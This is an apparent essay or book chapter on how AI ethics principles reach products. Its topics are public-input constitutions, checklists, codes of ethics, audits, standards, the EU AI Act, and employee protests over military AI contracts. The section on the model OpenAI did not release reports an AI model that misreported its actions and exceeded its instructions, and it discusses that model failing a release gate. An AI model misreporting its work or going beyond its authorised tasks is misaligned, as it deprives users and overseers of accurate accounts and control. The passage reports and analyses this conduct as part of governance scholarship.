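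### Anthropic's public constitution

Public opinion can shape language models unusually directly, because companies already train them on written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against a list of principles, the constitution, and the company uses those judgements to train it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles.

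Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, which had four main steps:

1. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on rules that others had proposed.
2. The researchers selected rules on the basis of the votes.
3. They grouped similar rules by hand and rewrote them as principles for training.
4. They trained a model on these principles and compared it with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic.

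Four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, did the rewriting together, and it left room for judgement. If people voted for a rule that the chatbot should not take sides, a researcher could turn it into a principle that favours giving each side equal space, or one that favours the answer best supported by evidence. The two principles would produce different answers when someone asked whether vaccines are safe.

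The public's model matched the company's on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this as a sign that more democratic training is possible. The result answers the practical objection that public input would make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the model did what people had voted for. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

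The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. The company still chose the rest of the constitution and whether to repeat the experiment.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI began with its "democratic inputs to AI" programme, which in 2023 gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out ways of consulting the public. By early 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

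That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a larger effort, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out the behaviour it wants from its models. The news site LLMBase, in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts the rate of agreement at 80% and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries.

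OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, it adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase reports that the changes included the rules about political content. OpenAI also released the survey data for other researchers to study.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the cases were. Nearly everyone would want a chatbot to refuse to help a stalker, and enough cases like that would produce high agreement with almost any sensible rules. Participants could also respond only to the cases OpenAI gave them. Anthropic's participants could propose their own rules, but OpenAI's exercise changed rules that the company actually uses.

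In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes collective alignment as an investment that will "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used. That overstates the public's control, because collective alignment is a survey whose results the company can overrule.

Both exercises were also about what a chatbot should say, which is only a small part of what people want from AI. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answers were making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). A company can't satisfy either demand by rewriting its chatbot's instructions. It could decide to grow more slowly, but neither company asked its participants to make that decision.

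### Is this participation or participation washing?

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultations that make an organisation look democratic without giving participants real influence. Both companies are open to this criticism because they chose the questions and kept the final decision. The best reply is that some rules did change, and that OpenAI published data outsiders can use to check its account.

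A company could go further by explaining why it rejects each popular proposal. Jakesch and colleagues similarly suggest that practitioners should have to justify choices that go against widely held preferences. The company would still make the decision, but it would be harder to quietly ignore what people want.

Another objection is that 1,000 people are too few to represent a country, let alone the world. This is a bigger problem for small groups than for a simple national poll. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and asking 10,000 would reduce it only to one. But if 50 of the 1,000 belong to a minority, the margin for that minority is about 14 points, and a sample spread evenly over 50 countries has only 20 people in each. Pollsters can address this by recruiting more people from groups that surveys tend to miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute's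 *How do people feel about AI* (2025) did this in Britain for people with low incomes or few digital skills and for Black and Asian people.

Companies can also influence survey answers by how they frame the questions. Anthropic wrote the lists of 17 hopes and 20 harms its respondents chose from. It counted people as worried if they were even "somewhat worried", so the 64% who feared job losses include people with only mild concerns. The results were still unflattering to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The independent poll in September 2026 also found strong support for human control.

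Open questions give the pollster less influence over the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named a threat to human existence, even though earlier pollsters had asked researchers to estimate its probability. This result still depends on the wording, because someone can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

A harder objection is that majorities can be wrong or unfair. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that Anthropic's process was a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. In a vote on whether a chatbot should prefer charts to written descriptions, 800 of 900 sighted participants might say yes, along with 10 of 100 blind participants. The rule would pass with 81% support, but it would make the chatbot nearly useless to the 90 blind participants who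 voted against it.

A company can avoid this by requiring a majority within each group, but someone then has to decide which groups count. It can also reject unfair proposals, as OpenAI did with some on principle. This protects minorities from a bad majority, but it also lets the company reject a proposal because it would be expensive. If a company's own staff decide instead of the public, they can be wrong too, and they are a smaller and less varied group.

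People outside the United States have even less say. Anthropic's experiment included only Americans, though people in many countries use its models. OpenAI's survey was international, and Anthropic has since interviewed people from 159 countries in 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. This substantially answers the objection, but everyone interviewed used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

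Many of the people an AI system affects never use it. Widder and Nafus's interviewee inspected videos of garment workers who were not customers of the software company, so a survey of its users would have missed them. To ask the workers what they wanted, the company would have needed permission from the client that was watching them.

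## Do checklists, reviews, standards and laws carry principles into products?

A company that knows what citizens want still needs a routine for putting it into products. The available measures range from lists of questions for a team to discuss to laws with large fines. There is little evidence that the milder measures change decisions, partly because researchers usually ask people what they think of a measure and seldom check what those people then build.

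### Starting with the people affected

Value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, is a way to consider values before anyone writes code. A team lists the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, and the values at stake for them. The team studies those people through interviews, surveys or observation, and works out how particular technical choices would help or harm each value.

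Under this method, the engineers who received the order for "object tracking" in a garment factory would have had to think about the workers at the start. But the method has no rule for weighing the workers' rest against the client's output. Its supporters mostly illustrate it with accounts of individual projects, which show that a team can work this way but not what the same team would have built without it.

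Values that never become requirements are easy to lose. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examines how scientists and engineers interviewed at Australia's national science agency turned principles into requirements. Privacy and security came up most often. Social and environmental wellbeing tended to remain an indirect aim. One interviewee said of a project on grass yields that "you do feel good" about work that helps the environment, but a product can't be tested against that feeling.

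### Checklists and toolkits

A checklist takes fewer resources than a study of everyone affected. Canca helped create one called The Box, which applies the distinction between core and instrumental principles. Developers use it to find a substitute for an instrumental principle that doesn't suit their system, and to recognise when they need an ethicist.

Checklists may also help employees raise concerns they already have. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. Some feared that raising fairness problems would harm their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker". With a checklist, the company asks the awkward question, so the employee doesn't have to. But the study was about what practitioners wanted from a checklist, so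 it can't show whether using one changes products.

Toolkits, which combine such questions with software and instructions, often leave out office politics. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Richmond Wong, Madaio and Nick Merrill examined 27 of them and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners. Many recommended involving the people affected, but gave little guidance on how to do it or how to win over a reluctant manager. The engineer at the invented bank could use such a toolkit to calculate the false positive rates in an afternoon, but it wouldn't help settle the dispute over lending policy.

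Practitioners seem to want more specific help than they get. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, 13% of respondents had used ethical design specifications, but 28% thought they would be useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which a fifth already had and 24% would find useful. Morley and colleagues suggest building ethical questions into teams' planning software, so that an ethics review becomes as normal as a code review.

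Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) later tried to meet this demand in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*. They started from an inventory of 106 methods and tools, removed those no longer available, and arranged the rest by stage of development. They added a section on self-driving cars and emailed a survey to 40 companies in that industry, receiving nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the resulting tool relatable but still wanted more precise instructions and examples.

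People ignore surveys for many reasons, so the low response is only weak evidence of low demand. The request for more precision matters more, because the tool was meant to be less abstract than earlier ones. A general tool may never be precise enough, since writing an exact instruction for a braking system would mean deciding how much risk to impose on pedestrians.

### What a team treats as out of scope

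A checklist's effect depends on the conversation that follows. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied these conversations among 16 people in four teams, three from large companies and one from an activist group. Each team played a card game in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user, and discuss what could go wrong. In interviews afterwards, the players compared the game with ethics discussions at work.

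The company employees said discussions at work were narrower. Some engineers dismissed a possible harm as "an edge case". When someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had instructions to use the models. One participant's company had internal ethics tools with specific questions, such as whether a model used protected demographic information, but the tools covered wider effects on society less thoroughly.

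Who was present could also affect what people said. One participant was comfortable discussing worker exploitation among peers but would not have raised it in front of managers. However, members of a team that played with their manager said they didn't censor themselves. That team's job was to give ethical guidance, so disagreement may have been a normal part of its work.

These are the impressions of a few people, and many other teams refused to take part because their work was too sensitive. Still, they suggest that a checklist can make some concerns harder to raise. For example, an engineer who finds age bias in a hiring tool can point to the item on fairness, but a colleague who thinks software shouldn't rank job applicants at all may find no relevant item, and the others can reply that the team has already covered ethics. Widder and colleagues doubt that games can change products directly,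 though the games may help employees find out who shares their concerns.

### An experiment with the ACM's code

Codes of ethics are broader than most checklists, and researchers have directly tested at least one. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version.

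Everyone then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of dilemmas), many based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The table gives the professionals' answers to five vignettes.

| What the professional would do | Saw the ACM code (49 people) | Did not see it (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Write software that cheats a regulator's test | 43% | 38% |
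| Sell user data to an advertising company | 31% | 39% |
| Tell a competitor about a serious security flaw | 71% | 59% |
| Tell a customer about a critical bug, now fixed | 51% | 48% |
| Keep software running for a hospital that hasn't paid | 71% | 50% |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only the students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

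This is good evidence that showing developers the code doesn't have a large effect on their decisions, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Even the 21-point difference in the hospital case was not statistically significant, because the groups were small and the researchers corrected for running many tests. On most of the vignettes, the professionals who saw the code were slightly more likely to choose the more honest or careful option. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with general encouragement rather than with no ethical prompt at all.

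The participants were also only predicting what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. The experiment can't show what happens when an employer enforces a code or an employee uses one to justify a refusal. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, which limits how much it could have influenced them at work.

A side finding that may be more useful came from the vignette about cheating a regulator. The vignette resembled Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences could influence developers. But the study didn't randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those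 who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

### Audits and process standards

In an ethics-based audit, an auditor checks an organisation's conduct or systems against stated principles. Only 6% of Morley and colleagues' respondents had used an external audit. Many worked for start-ups, which can seldom afford one. Auditors also need an agreed standard to check against. Several interviewees proposed requiring AI companies to insure themselves against ethical harms, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect them.

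*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, is one of the few detailed accounts of an AI ethics audit. It describes a 12-month case study at the drug company AstraZeneca. The main difficulties also arise in other kinds of corporate governance: applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they work, and measuring the results. Drug companies are used to inspections, so an audit is probably harder to introduce at a typical software firm. Because results are hard to measure, audits are also as open to decoupling as internal ethics reviews are.

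Timing is another weakness. The Australian interviewees described risk assessments that Sanderson and colleagues call "do-once-and-forget". A team might complete a long privacy assessment before launch and never return to it, even if the system keeps learning from new data. Some interviewees thought certificates would help if they were based on a common standard.

Two international standards partly address how to carry principles into products. One of them, IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a design process. A team identifies the people a system affects, finds out which values matter to them, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that it can trace through the design. The process is similar to value sensitive design but adds records that others can check.

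ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. Outside auditors can then certify the company's management system.

Both standards mainly concern procedures, and neither determines which values should take priority. The invented bank could probably earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with either of its lending policies. The certificate would still be somewhat useful, because the bank would have to make someone responsible for the risks and record how it handled them. But it would not prove that the loans were fair.

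### The model that OpenAI did not release

A release gate is a set of tests that a model must pass before launch. Unlike a discussion or a certificate, it can stop a particular product if the company sets the pass mark in advance and someone has the authority to enforce it. Companies can also put gates before other stages. OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation", which tests whether a model behaves as intended and must take place before staff can use models such as GPT-6 Astra internally.

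In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters and other outlets reported. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

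Evidence like this is missing for most of the other instruments. A product failed the company's standard, and the company gave up a launch shortly before its own developer conference. Many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed could only plead for a delay at that stage.

The case is less convincing as evidence that companies will put the public's interests first. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for the customer who pays for it, so safety and commercial interests roughly coincided. A more accurate system for catching garment workers at rest would easily pass the same tests. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain described the bar only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell.

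Failing a behaviour test also has different consequences from crossing a threshold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI could still release the model but had to strengthen its safeguards first.

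OpenAI can also change the policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold. The revision may not weaken the framework, and the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. But a requirement constrains a company less when that company can change it, and voluntary promises to pause development have the same problem.

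A test just before launch comes after the developer has spent most of the money. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it proposed a much earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a requirement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

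### How fairness becomes a legal duty

A law changes who can complain when a company ignores a principle. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission listed "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, but a bank could endorse that phrase without acting on it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned part of the requirement into a duty for "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and ranking job applicants.

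Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk system to train and test it on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

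"Sufficiently representative" is still too vague for an engineer to test. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one for managing bias. Once the Commission has recognised such a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but must show that it is good enough.

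Turning a principle into a legal article and then into a standard makes the duty more precise, but it also moves decisions to people few citizens have heard of. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would make value-laden choices with little democratic control. A standard can reasonably specify how a bank should measure bias, but it would be odd for a technical committee to decide how much profit the bank should give up for equal access. If the committee doesn't decide that, the bank will still have to.

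The duties also apply later than the EU first planned. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review. The high-risk rules for uses such as lending and hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Delays in writing the technical standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for the change.

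The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Banning a whole type of product requires much less interpretation than imposing a duty to be fair, because no one has to choose an acceptable error rate.

Even after 2027, the bank will mostly check its own compliance, because the Act lets providers of lending and hiring systems assess themselves without an outside auditor. Regulators can investigate later, so the strength of the duty will depend partly on whether they have the staff to do so.

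### Does compliance replace judgement?

Critics worry that legal duties lead developers to stop thinking once they have met the minimum. Some evidence supports this. The Australian practitioners interviewed by Orr and Davis checked the law first and often treated ethics as an extra. Morley and colleagues found that 41% of their respondents' companies claimed to follow principles of privacy and security, compared with 7% for autonomy and solidarity. They think data protection law explains much of the emphasis on privacy, and warn that practitioners can learn from the law what they could do but not what they should do.

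The same figures also support the other side. Privacy got attention because companies had to pay for it. Autonomy and solidarity, which companies were free to pursue as they judged best, got very little. If legal duties had displaced much independent ethical judgement, there should be more of it in areas the law doesn't cover. Some of Morley and colleagues' interviewees even asked for enforceable standards, provided they were practical.

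Legal duties can also give developers leverage over people who outrank them. In one of the Australian projects described by Sanderson and colleagues, a team realised that its client might be breaking privacy rules. The team confirmed this with the agency's privacy officer and then warned the client, who had been unaware. Because the duty was a legal one, the team did not have to persuade the client to care about privacy or risk a reputation for being negative.

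But this leverage has limits. Volkswagen's managers went ahead with the cheating software over engineers' objections, even though it was plainly illegal. According to McNamara and colleagues, the engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the scandal had cost the company $30 billion by 2017. A duty is most useful to employees who can safely report a breach, which depends on whistleblower law. The scandal also shows that a product can pass an official test without meeting the standard behind it.

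A company can meet its legal duties and keep a stricter policy of its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the AI Act, uses legal thresholds based on computing power. OpenAI also keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law. It can't lower the minimum set by the legal document on its own, but it can update the voluntary framework faster when a new risk appears.

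Whether a duty discourages judgement probably depends on what it requires. A rule that every lender must equalise approval rates would leave engineers nothing to decide, and would be wrong for some loans. A duty to look for bias, act on it and keep a record still leaves the difficult choice to engineers, but makes it harder for them to avoid. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool scores older applicants lower can already cite European law against age discrimination. From December 2027, the engineer can also tell a manager who has promised delivery on Friday that the company must investigate the bias before selling the tool.

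## What happens when employees object together?

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, so an engineer who objects to a weapons contract can't cite it to a manager. Thousands of technology workers have instead tried to change such contracts together, through open letters, court briefs, resignations and a union. Google's staff clearly won one of these disputes in 2018 and lost a similar one in 2026.

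### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. The company said the system only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses, but the military could use the results to choose targets. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

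A few days later Google published its AI principles, with a list of applications it would not pursue. Alex Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes two of them: weapons meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". These were red lines, uses that a company says it will refuse whatever the benefit. The protesters had asked for a broader promise, that Google would never build technology for war, but the company said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

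The pledge seems to have had some effect. Later in 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But the company also lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so the principles were probably not the only reason.

The 2018 protest changed what Google did, but it didn't stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and by 2024 the Pentagon was using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The protest succeeded for engineers who didn't want to contribute to such strikes, but not for those who wanted to prevent them.

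### Contracts with Israel at Google and Microsoft

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Some of their employees objected in an open letter that year. Google has said that the contract isn't aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. However, Sam Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract gives Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers advanced AI tools.

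In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted work. The next month, 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI lab, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the lab's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google kept Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

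A protest at Microsoft had more success. Some employees had campaigned for over a year against the company's work for the Israeli military. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several of them. Microsoft hired lawyers to examine the report, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith told staff that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

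It is hard to say how much credit the protesters deserve. In May 2025, when they were already campaigning, Microsoft said its own review had found no evidence of Israel using its products to harm people in Gaza. The company acted only after journalists described a specific use that broke its terms of service. But they had relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft, so employees may have contributed more by talking to journalists than by occupying an office. The result was also limited, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

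### Google removes its red lines

On February 4, 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. In an announcement co-written by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, the company described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. It said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

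Hassabis later told DeepMind staff that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner. A charitable reading is that the revision kept the 2018 document's test, under which Google should proceed with risky technology only when the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But a red line is meant to exclude some uses from any such weighing, and Turner argues that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". For an employee who had joined because of the weapons pledge, removing it was a large change.

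In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts quoted in Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought the contract also required Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevented a lawful use.

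The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to, because American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles. Experts told Nolan that this would amount to mass surveillance in practice.

Google defended its military work in a memo to staff, saying that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokeswoman said that the company still shared the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google could also point to the Pentagon's May 1 announcement, which named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In October, Google said that it reviews all public-sector contracts in a consistent way, which includes checking them against its AI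 principles.

Turner notes that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, and accepts this as a sign that Google's ethics review can have real force. Reviewers know what a drone contract is for, but they have no specific use to assess if a customer can use Gemini for anything lawful on a network that Google can't see.

### The campaign inside DeepMind

Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind. In January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead, he began asking Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. The next month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he shifted his focus to stopping Google from making a similar agreement.

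Turner's plan relied on the threat of departures, and he thought Google could ignore losing 100 ordinary engineers but not a few people it could hardly replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner did not want to rely on a larger group of senior staff because he thought Google could break it up with large bonuses. If a few people accepted them and stayed, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything.

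About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts that would allow uses such as missile defence but forbid mass profiling and autonomous targeting without human control. A review body would advise on each contract. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would list each time they did. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, they never sent him an assessment, and Google signed the Pentagon agreement a few weeks later.

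Hassabis doubted such structures. In a remark Turner quotes, he predicted that a board overseeing such decisions would probably fail under real pressure. He preferred to rely on mutual trust and take part in leaders' decisions. His argument is serious because an adviser whom executives trust may prevent things that outsiders never hear about. But Turner points out that an executive faces the same pressure as a board and also has company shares and friendships at stake. The April contract contained no binding limits on the two uses that worried staff most, so employees could see little that trust had achieved.

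Turner's account is detailed, but he wrote it as a disappointed participant. He does not describe what Dean said at their one lunch. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least some binding terms, but Google might have refused to give way even to Dean. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, though Turner accepts that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon.

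### Support for a rival

Employees also tried to act across companies. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the demands that Anthropic was refusing, and warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear the other would give in.

A company that refuses alone loses business to its rivals and may anger the government. If all the companies refuse, they are much harder to replace or punish. But each company has to trust the others to hold out, and employees can't make that promise for their employers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

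In March, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Such a brief lets people who aren't parties to a case give the court their views. The signers argued as experts that their competitor's concerns were legitimate. Eighteen came from DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. Dean also signed, publicly taking a position while his employer stayed silent.

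The brief had an effect outside the court. In a New York Times report that Turner quotes, a former official said the signatures had added to worries in the government that Google might withdraw from military work again. Google's withdrawal in 2018 had made it a less attractive supplier, but the Pentagon hesitated for only a few weeks.

Outside experts were less willing to act. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February, Turner saw nearly everyone raise their hands for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business freely. The association's interim director promised to poll members, but according to Turner the poll never happened and no statement followed. One reason he heard was that too little time remained before the Pentagon's deadline. That may have been true, but Google did not sign for another two months.

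As Google's talks with the Pentagon neared their end, more than 600 employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

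Refusing all classified work would also exclude uses that hardly anyone objects to, such as translating documents. Turner signed the letter even though he thought it set the limit in the wrong place. But employees without security clearance could more easily tell whether Google was keeping to the letter's demand than to his own proposal.

### Resignations and a union

Turner resigned after the agreement. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android phone security, was leaving over the company's military contracts.

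Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. One, Sofia Liguori, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after news of the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would benefit society overall. The other, Andreas Kirsch, thought Google had no apparent right to veto how the Pentagon used the company's AI, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

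These departures could hurt Google, but the harm is hard to measure. Insiders who spoke to Fortune (2026) listed a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among DeepMind's troubles, alongside delayed models and the loss of prominent staff. Some of those staff went to competitors for other reasons. Resignations can also weaken later protests, because the people who care most leave first. One current employee told the BBC that young recruits could fill the vacancies, calling it "a changing of the guard".

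Some of those who stayed tried to form a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition jointly with a second union, Unite. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. They also wanted the old weapons pledge back, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

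Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. On November 12 the unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

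Even if the unions win recognition, they may not get to negotiate about weapons. According to Ariella Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), DeepMind argues that employees can bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts the company takes. British law largely supports this. If the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides can agree to discuss more. A recognised union would still give employees an organisation that management can't ignore and some protection when they speak out.

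### What separated success from failure?

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that protests work by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Continuing has to harm the company more than stopping would. The table compares five disputes, including one at OpenAI. Its agreement with the Pentagon led to staff dissent, a boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

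| Dispute | Did the public know of a specific use? | Was the government openly punishing a company that refused? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, drone footage | No | Google let the contract lapse and adopted a weapons pledge |
| Google and Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Partly, but Google disputed military uses | No | Google kept the contract and fired protesters |
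| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes, recorded phone calls | No | Microsoft disabled some services and fired protesters |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | No | Yes | OpenAI kept the contract but promised to renegotiate parts |
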